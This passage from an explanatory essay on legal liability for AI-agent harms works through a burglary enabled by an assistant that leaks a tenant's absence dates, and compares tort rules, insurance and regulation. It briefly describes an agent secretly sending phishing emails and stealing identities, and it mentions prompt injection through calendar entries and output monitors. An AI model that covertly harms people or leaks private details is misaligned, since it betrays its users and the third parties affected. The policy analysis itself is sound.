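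American states divide the loss differently. Florida mostly uses several liability. Texas generally lets a victim collect the full amount only from a defendant that is more than 50 percent responsible. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as stolen property, but not for pain and suffering.

In version A, the tenant may be able to avoid the limits of several liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant that failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also responsible for the wrongdoer's share. If the agency should have guarded against staff passing absence dates to burglars, it would owe its own 25 percent and the staff member's 50 percent, and the tenant could recover everything. Vicarious liability for the staff member would have the same effect, but a court is unlikely to impose it.

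### Dividing the loss by causal contribution

A jury sets its percentages by judgement. Game theory has a more exact method, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each part's share is the extra harm that becomes possible when it is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added one at a time.

The calendar reader, the address lookup and the message sender were all necessary for the burglary. In any order, harm becomes possible only when the last tool is added, so that tool is responsible for the whole $100,000 for that order. Each tool comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each bears a third of the loss, or about $33,333.

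The result changes if one part has a substitute. Suppose the burglar already knows that the tenant is away and needs only the address, which either of two lookups can supply. The message sender is still necessary, but neither lookup is necessary on its own.

| Order of joining | Part that makes the harm possible |
|---|---|
| Lookup 1, lookup 2, sender | Sender |
| Lookup 1, sender, lookup 2 | Sender |
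| Lookup 2, lookup 1, sender | Sender |
| Lookup 2, sender, lookup 1 | Sender |
| Sender, lookup 1, lookup 2 | Lookup 1 |
| Sender, lookup 2, lookup 1 | Lookup 2 |

The sender bears two thirds of the loss, and each lookup bears one sixth. The but-for test would have excused both lookups, but the Shapley value gives each a small share because each would have been necessary if the other had been absent. If the burglar also needs the calendar reader for the dates, the sender and the calendar reader bear five twelfths each, and the lookups bear one twelfth each.

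The method is consistent, but courts could not use it alone, because it does not account for fault. The message sender's provider would owe $66,667 for delivering a text as it was supposed to. The burglar was necessary too, and if he counted as a part, he would bear no more than any other necessary part. The result also depends on how the court counts the parts. If the calendar reader's supplier split its product into two necessary services, there would be four necessary parts instead of three, and that supplier's share would rise from a third to a half, even though the burglary was the same.

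The *Restatement (Third)* tells courts to consider the nature of each defendant's conduct, including what it knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. An expert could still use the Shapley value to measure the causal connection by applying it to careless acts instead of tools. In version B, suppose the burglary would not have happened if either the developer had added the check or the agency had hidden the dates from the assistant. Both failures were necessary, so each company's starting share of the loss is $50,000. A jury could then increase the developer's share because the developer knew more about how often agents disclose private details.

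## What does each liability rule lead companies to do?

Companies choose their precautions before any harm occurs, when they can only estimate what share of a loss a court might assign to them. An agent developer that expects to pay nothing for burglaries has little financial reason to prevent them. One that expects to pay for every burglary may add safeguards, raise its prices or stop selling to letting agencies. Economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, mostly in cases involving cars and factories.

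Legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should, within the limits of justice, reduce the combined cost of accidents, accident prevention and the legal system. His work led to the idea that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to act, and nobody else spends money on a worse precaution. The idea is harder to apply when the companies barely know each other and can't tell which of them is the cheapest cost avoider.

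The cheapest cost avoider may be someone other than the wrongdoer. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve a client's false accounts. An agent platform is in that position when it can refuse to send a message. But according to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), such liability is justified only if, together with the direct liability of wrongdoers and their firms, it deters wrongs more cheaply than the alternatives, which is difficult to show. Showing this is even harder when there are several gatekeepers. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, criticises earlier work for assuming that one gatekeeper acts alone, when lawyers, bankers and accountants on the same deal depend on one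 another's checks. A model developer, a platform and a tool provider also depend on one another's checks.

### A monitor and a check

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an agent on a platform will cause a $100,000 loss like the tenant's this year, which makes the expected loss $10,000. For $3,000, the platform can buy a monitor that looks for private details in outgoing messages. The monitor is worth buying because it cuts the chance to 3 percent, which saves $7,000 in expected losses. One of the tool providers can add its own check for $1,000, but that isn't worth the cost because it would cut the chance by only half a percentage point and save $500.

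The table shows what the platform can expect to pay under different rules, including the price of the monitor if it buys one. It assumes that the platform cares only about money and that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Does the platform buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for intended harm | $0 | $3,000 | No |
| Liability only for known harm, if only the monitor reveals it | $0 | $6,000 | No |
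| Negligence, if reasonable care requires the monitor | $10,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $10,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability for one sixth of the loss | $1,667 | $3,500 | No |
| Strict liability for the whole loss, if the platform has only $40,000 | $4,000 | $4,200 | No |

The first row resembles the rule the U.S. Supreme Court adopted for contributory copyright infringement in *Cox*. Under this rule, a platform that doesn't want the burglary owes nothing, so the monitor only costs it money. Cox had cut off just 32 subscribers for infringement even when serving known infringers could still make it liable.

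Negligence works well only if courts would call the platform careless for leaving out the monitor. If they ask only whether the platform followed common practice, and no competitor has a monitor, the platform can leave it out too and save $3,000. Courts can also demand too much. After a burglary, a $1,000 check looks cheap to a jury. A tool provider that expects a jury to find it negligent for omitting the check will add it to escape liability for the whole $100,000, even though the check costs twice what it saves.

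Strict liability for the tool provider alone would be worse. The provider would face an expected bill of $10,000 for a risk it can hardly affect. It still wouldn't add its check, because the check would cut that bill by only $500. It would have to charge more, persuade the platform to buy the monitor, or leave the market.

### When it pays not to know

The second row of the table describes a platform that is liable only for losses it knew about and failed to prevent. Without the monitor, the platform doesn't know about any losses, so it owes nothing. The monitoring software costs $3,000. Using it also makes the platform liable when an alert arrives but the message goes out anyway, which adds $3,000 in expected damages and doubles the total cost of monitoring.

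Excusing companies that respond properly to alerts would not be enough to make the platform buy the monitor, because it would still pay $3,000 with the monitor and nothing without it. The platform would buy the monitor if courts treated it as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, but that is close to an ordinary negligence rule. Outside warnings also help, because if tenants can report leaks by email, the platform can't stay ignorant just by not buying a monitor.

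### A share of the loss

In the letting-agency case, as many as six companies could share the loss: the model developer, the platform, three tool providers and the agency. If each owed a sixth, the monitor would save the platform only $1,167 of the $7,000, so the platform would not spend $3,000 on it. Under strict liability, the monitor pays for itself only if the platform's share is above 43 percent. Under negligence, a share above 30 percent is enough, because a platform that buys the monitor owes nothing. Joint and several liability doesn't give the platform enough reason to buy the monitor if it can recover the other five shares afterwards.

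Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same weakness among people who share what they produce together. Each does all of their own extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so they all do too little. One solution is for an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to what the team produced. In the burglary example, each of the six companies might owe $100,000, with the tenant receiving $100,000 and the state keeping the rest. The platform would then gain the full $7,000 from the monitor. Ordinary damages do not work this way, but fines and punitive damages can have a similar effect. Under this scheme, the companies would together owe six times the loss, so they would all have a strong reason to hide burglaries.

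### Companies too poor to pay

A company can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one, so he takes too little care or takes up a risky activity he should have avoided.

Under strict liability, a platform with $40,000 to lose gains only 7 percent of that, or $2,800, from the monitor, so it doesn't buy it. Only platforms with more than about $42,900 to lose do. Under negligence, platforms with more than $30,000 to lose buy the monitor, because it removes their liability altogether instead of making liability less likely. Shavell found that the problem is generally smaller under negligence for this reason.

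Ramakrishnan applies the point to AI disasters. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent risk. The comprehensive programme would reduce the expected harm by a further $1.8 billion, but it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $45 million, less than the extra $190 million it costs. Strict liability therefore gives even a very rich company no financial reason to choose the comprehensive programme. Negligence gives the company some reason, since good precautions may persuade a jury that it was careful.

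A developer facing bankruptcy may also become more reckless. If it has already caused a loss it cannot pay for, it has little left to lose and may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that such a developer would race to build more powerful AI.

### How much to use agents

Even with the monitor, a 3 percent chance of burglary remains. Under negligence, the tenant bears that risk because the platform has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, the platform bears it and will try to include the expected loss of $3,000 in its price.

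The difference between negligence and strict liability affects how much people use agents. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses driving as its main example. A driver who is liable only when careless will drive carefully but may go out on a whim, because he does not pay for the accidents that careful driving still causes. A driver who pays for every accident also considers whether the trip is worth it. The same applies to sellers. If taxi drivers have to compensate every pedestrian they hit, fares rise and people take fewer taxis.

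Suppose one letting agency accounts for the whole risk, and the assistant is worth $2,000 a year more to the agency than it costs to supply, including the monitor. Under negligence, the agency buys it. Under strict liability, the price rises by $3,000 to cover the expected burglary loss, and the agency goes back to asking for quotes by phone. This is the better result because the expected loss is greater than the benefit. The argument is weaker if the assistant also benefits people who do not pay for it.

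No liability rule leads everyone to choose the right level of activity. Shavell shows that drivers and pedestrians would both travel the right amount only if each group bore the full loss from accidents, which a payment from one group to the other cannot achieve. Placing the loss on the companies is easier to justify because tenants can do little about what an agent sends.

### Contracts and reputation

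Companies can bargain around a liability rule. If the law placed the whole loss on a tool provider, the provider could offer the platform $4,000 to buy the $3,000 monitor. Both would gain, since the monitor would save the provider $7,000. If six companies bore equal shares of the loss, each could contribute $500 to the monitor and save $1,167. But each would prefer that the others pay, and a platform with 2,000 tool providers can't negotiate with them all.

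More often, a company with bargaining power uses a contract to pass on its losses. If the letting agency has agreed to indemnify the platform and can afford to, the platform gains nothing from the monitor unless the agency will pay more for an assistant that has one. A well-informed agency would, but a small agency probably could not tell whether the monitor worked. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model bill, developers of the most powerful AI use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

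Reputation can partly replace liability. A platform that isn't liable would still buy the monitor if a burglary would lose it more than about $42,900 in business. Reputation only has this effect if customers know which platforms are safer. Shavell describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not which ones are clean. A restaurant that improves its kitchen can't charge more, so it has no reason to improve it. Letting agencies also have less reason than diners to care about safety, because the tenants suffer the burglaries.

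Lawsuits can reveal some of the missing information. Ramakrishnan notes that claimants who must prove negligence have to investigate what the company did, and cites research finding that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they have to pay. Strict liability gives claimants less reason to investigate because they don't have to prove negligence.

### Insurance

A well-informed insurer would charge the platform about $10,000 a year for full cover, or $3,000 if the platform had the monitor. The lower premium would persuade the platform to buy the monitor. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the monitor was running, the premium would be the same either way and the platform wouldn't buy it. Shavell notes that insurers can check that a safety device is installed more easily than they can check behaviour, such as how well a company trains its staff. A monitor involves both,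 because it has to be installed and somebody has to act on its alerts.

Companies with little money have less reason to buy insurance. If a company with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for liability it would have escaped through bankruptcy. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money may shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

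In 2026 some insurers moved the other way. In January, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. WR Berkley, another insurer, had drafted an even wider exclusion for some of its business policies. Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of agents may run on the same AI model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If the letting agency's policy contains such an exclusion, neither the agency nor the tenant can count on an insurer to pay. An insurer that excludes AI altogether also gives its customers no discount for safer agents.

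### What suppliers and platforms have done

Medical implants provide the best-known example of suppliers leaving a market. In the 1980s a company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with a material containing DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but it spent millions of dollars defending itself after earning only a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. In the early 1990s DuPont and other suppliers announced that they would stop or restrict sales of materials for permanent implants.

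Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to keep those materials available. The Act protects a supplier that did not make or sell the implant, as long as the material met the buyer's specifications, and lets a judge dismiss the supplier early in the case. Suppliers already had a good defence under the rule on sound parts, but they had to pay lawyers to establish it. A company that sells address lookups for a few dollars a month is in a similar position to DuPont. If one lawsuit would cost more than all its sales to agent platforms bring in, it may stop selling to them even though it expects to win.

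Online services have often reacted to liability by removing too much. Under the copyright safe harbour, a host loses little by removing a lawful file but may owe damages if it keeps an unlawful one. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. Nearly 30 percent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work. Those figures measure the senders' mistakes, but some services told the researchers they removed material when in doubt.

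In a small 2004 experiment, the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained to them in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven providers removed the text. An agent platform with a similar incentive to avoid liability might block every message that mentions a date.

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (2018), or FOSTA, affected more than the conduct it targeted. It reduced websites' immunity from liability for sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Within two days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking or prostitution. "Any tool or service can be misused," it explained. Reddit closed several forums at about the same time. By early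 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Craigslist closed its whole personal advertisements section even though the new crime required intent. In the simple calculation above, an intent-only rule leads a platform to do nothing, but that calculation assumes companies know what courts will decide, and Craigslist could not be sure. The advertisements were also free to post, so closing the section lost it little income. Platforms are most likely to overreact where the legal risk is unclear and the service earns them little. An agent platform might keep its profitable shopping tools and drop a free tool that helps tenants find a shelter.

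Companies can also redesign a product to fit a rule without making it safer. After the Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's computers, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised agent developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. The advice makes sense under the anti-hacking statute, but an agent that sends its requests from the user's computer can do just as much damage.

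### Does liability punish companies for finding risks?

Ramakrishnan argues in his 2026 article that any liability for harm, even under rules that don't require a company to have known of the danger, can discourage a developer from testing its models and publishing what it finds. Test results may help a victim show what caused the harm. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A careful company can use the same results to defend itself, but it can't know in advance whether they will help it or the victim. California's complaint against OpenAI, for instance, relies on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents.

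Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because regulation is weaker and the developers have most of the expertise. The public depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability only a partial cure for companies' incentive to stay ignorant of their own carelessness. A company that pays for all harm gains less from that ignorance, and in the table, a platform that can pay buys the monitor under strict liability. But evidence of blame would still increase punitive damages, and evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the company, because causation would be most of what the victim had to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between selling access to a model through its own servers and publishing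 the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it. The servers keep records that could connect the model to a cyberattack, while published weights leave few traces, so the developer may owe less if it chooses the riskier release. Under negligence, a jury can at least count that choice against it.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, defends strict liability mainly because he expects courts to define negligence too narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have used a lighter car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would make the company consider both questions.

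Ramakrishnan disagrees about what courts can do. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat the release of an AI model differently. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. This is some evidence for his view, but the suits are recent and few have reached a jury. Weil's concern seems more serious for ordinary harms such as the burglary, where an agent developer can point to common practice and most jurors would not consider the sale itself reckless.

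Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether subsidies can keep liability from discouraging useful features. A developer that pays for all the harm a model does, but collects only part of the benefit, may remove features that do more good than harm. Weil would subsidize useful AI to offset this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still save money by blocking any feature that might lead to a claim. A subsidy precise enough to change that decision would be very hard to administer. Weil responds to the broader worry about innovation by arguing that companies will still invest in AI if it is as valuable as they expect, and that society already makes polluters pay for damage caused by producing useful goods.

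Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody seems to be at fault. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could sue the model developer if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would help the burgled tenant less. The agent developer could have foreseen that its assistant would disclose too much, so the tenant could not use the bill to sue the model developer. This also seems to put the incentive in the right place, because the agent developer can add the monitor.

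### The case for rules in advance

A regulator could order platforms to install the monitor. If the regulator checked and the penalty was high enough, a platform would have to buy it even if it owed only a sixth of the loss, had no money to pay damages or preferred not to know. Ramakrishnan concludes that the most advanced AI needs such rules, with government officials or independent experts who can make sure developers investigate dangers before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing.

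Ramakrishnan also suggests how legislatures could improve liability. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Its directors could be personally liable if it had caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used. These penalties would make it expensive for developers to stay ignorant of harms, although he doubts that this would be enough.

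Weil objects that regulators must agree on the risks before they can write rules, and that experts disagree profoundly about the risks of AI. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because a company pays according to the harm that actually occurs. Liability also gives a company a reason to keep improving, whereas a company that has met a regulator's requirement has little reason to do more. A rule can also require a precaution that costs more than it saves. On a platform where the chance of a burglary was only 1 percent, a monitor that reduced it in the same proportion would save $700 but still cost $3,000, so a rule that required every platform to buy one would waste $2,300 there.

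Few of these writers would rely on only one method. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better, since each covers some of the other's gaps. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's own plan combines strict liability with punitive damages for uninsurable risks and a rule set in advance that requires more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase.

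How well liability works depends heavily on how large the harm could be. An established platform can pay for the losses from a burglary, so liability can give it a reason to prevent one if its share of the damages is large enough. No developer could pay for a disaster that costs trillions of dollars, and the threat of a judgment that large would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does. The argument for regulation is therefore much stronger for disasters of that size.

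Supporters of strict liability still often start with disasters. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains seriously risky even when everyone is careful. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. The burglary would fall far below that threshold. The bill would leave ordinary negligence and product liability claims in place, and would not by itself ensure that a bankrupt developer could pay.

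### Small and open-source tool providers

The model bill exempts tool providers and deployers, and cancels contracts that require others to indemnify the developer. In the example with the monitor, exempting the tool provider has no downside, because its check wasn't worth buying. The exemption also protects the provider from lawsuits that might drive it out of business.

Open-source providers are especially likely to withdraw. A volunteer earns nothing from publishing a free calendar connector, so even a small risk of being sued may be a reason to take it down. Liability would rarely help a victim either, because the volunteer probably couldn't pay $100,000. Compulsory insurance would make payment possible but might cost more than the volunteer would spend. The EU directive avoids this problem by exempting non-commercial open-source software.

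Exempting tool providers from liability doesn't guarantee that platforms will keep their tools. If a platform is strictly liable for everything its agents do, and reviewing each tool costs $500 a year, it will drop a tool that brings in $200 a year. It may also accept only providers with insurance and a large legal department. Users would then have fewer tools and large providers would have fewer competitors, even though the law placed no duty on small providers.

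A complete exemption also goes too far when the tool provider is the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the maker of the calendar reader could spend $100 to mark text from outsiders, which would cut the chance of a successful prompt injection by two percentage points. If a successful injection would cause a $100,000 loss, the mark would reduce the expected loss by $2,000. The platform may be unable to mark the text itself because it can't see who wrote each calendar entry. A duty limited to such cheap precautions would give the provider a reason to add the mark without making it liable for the whole agent.
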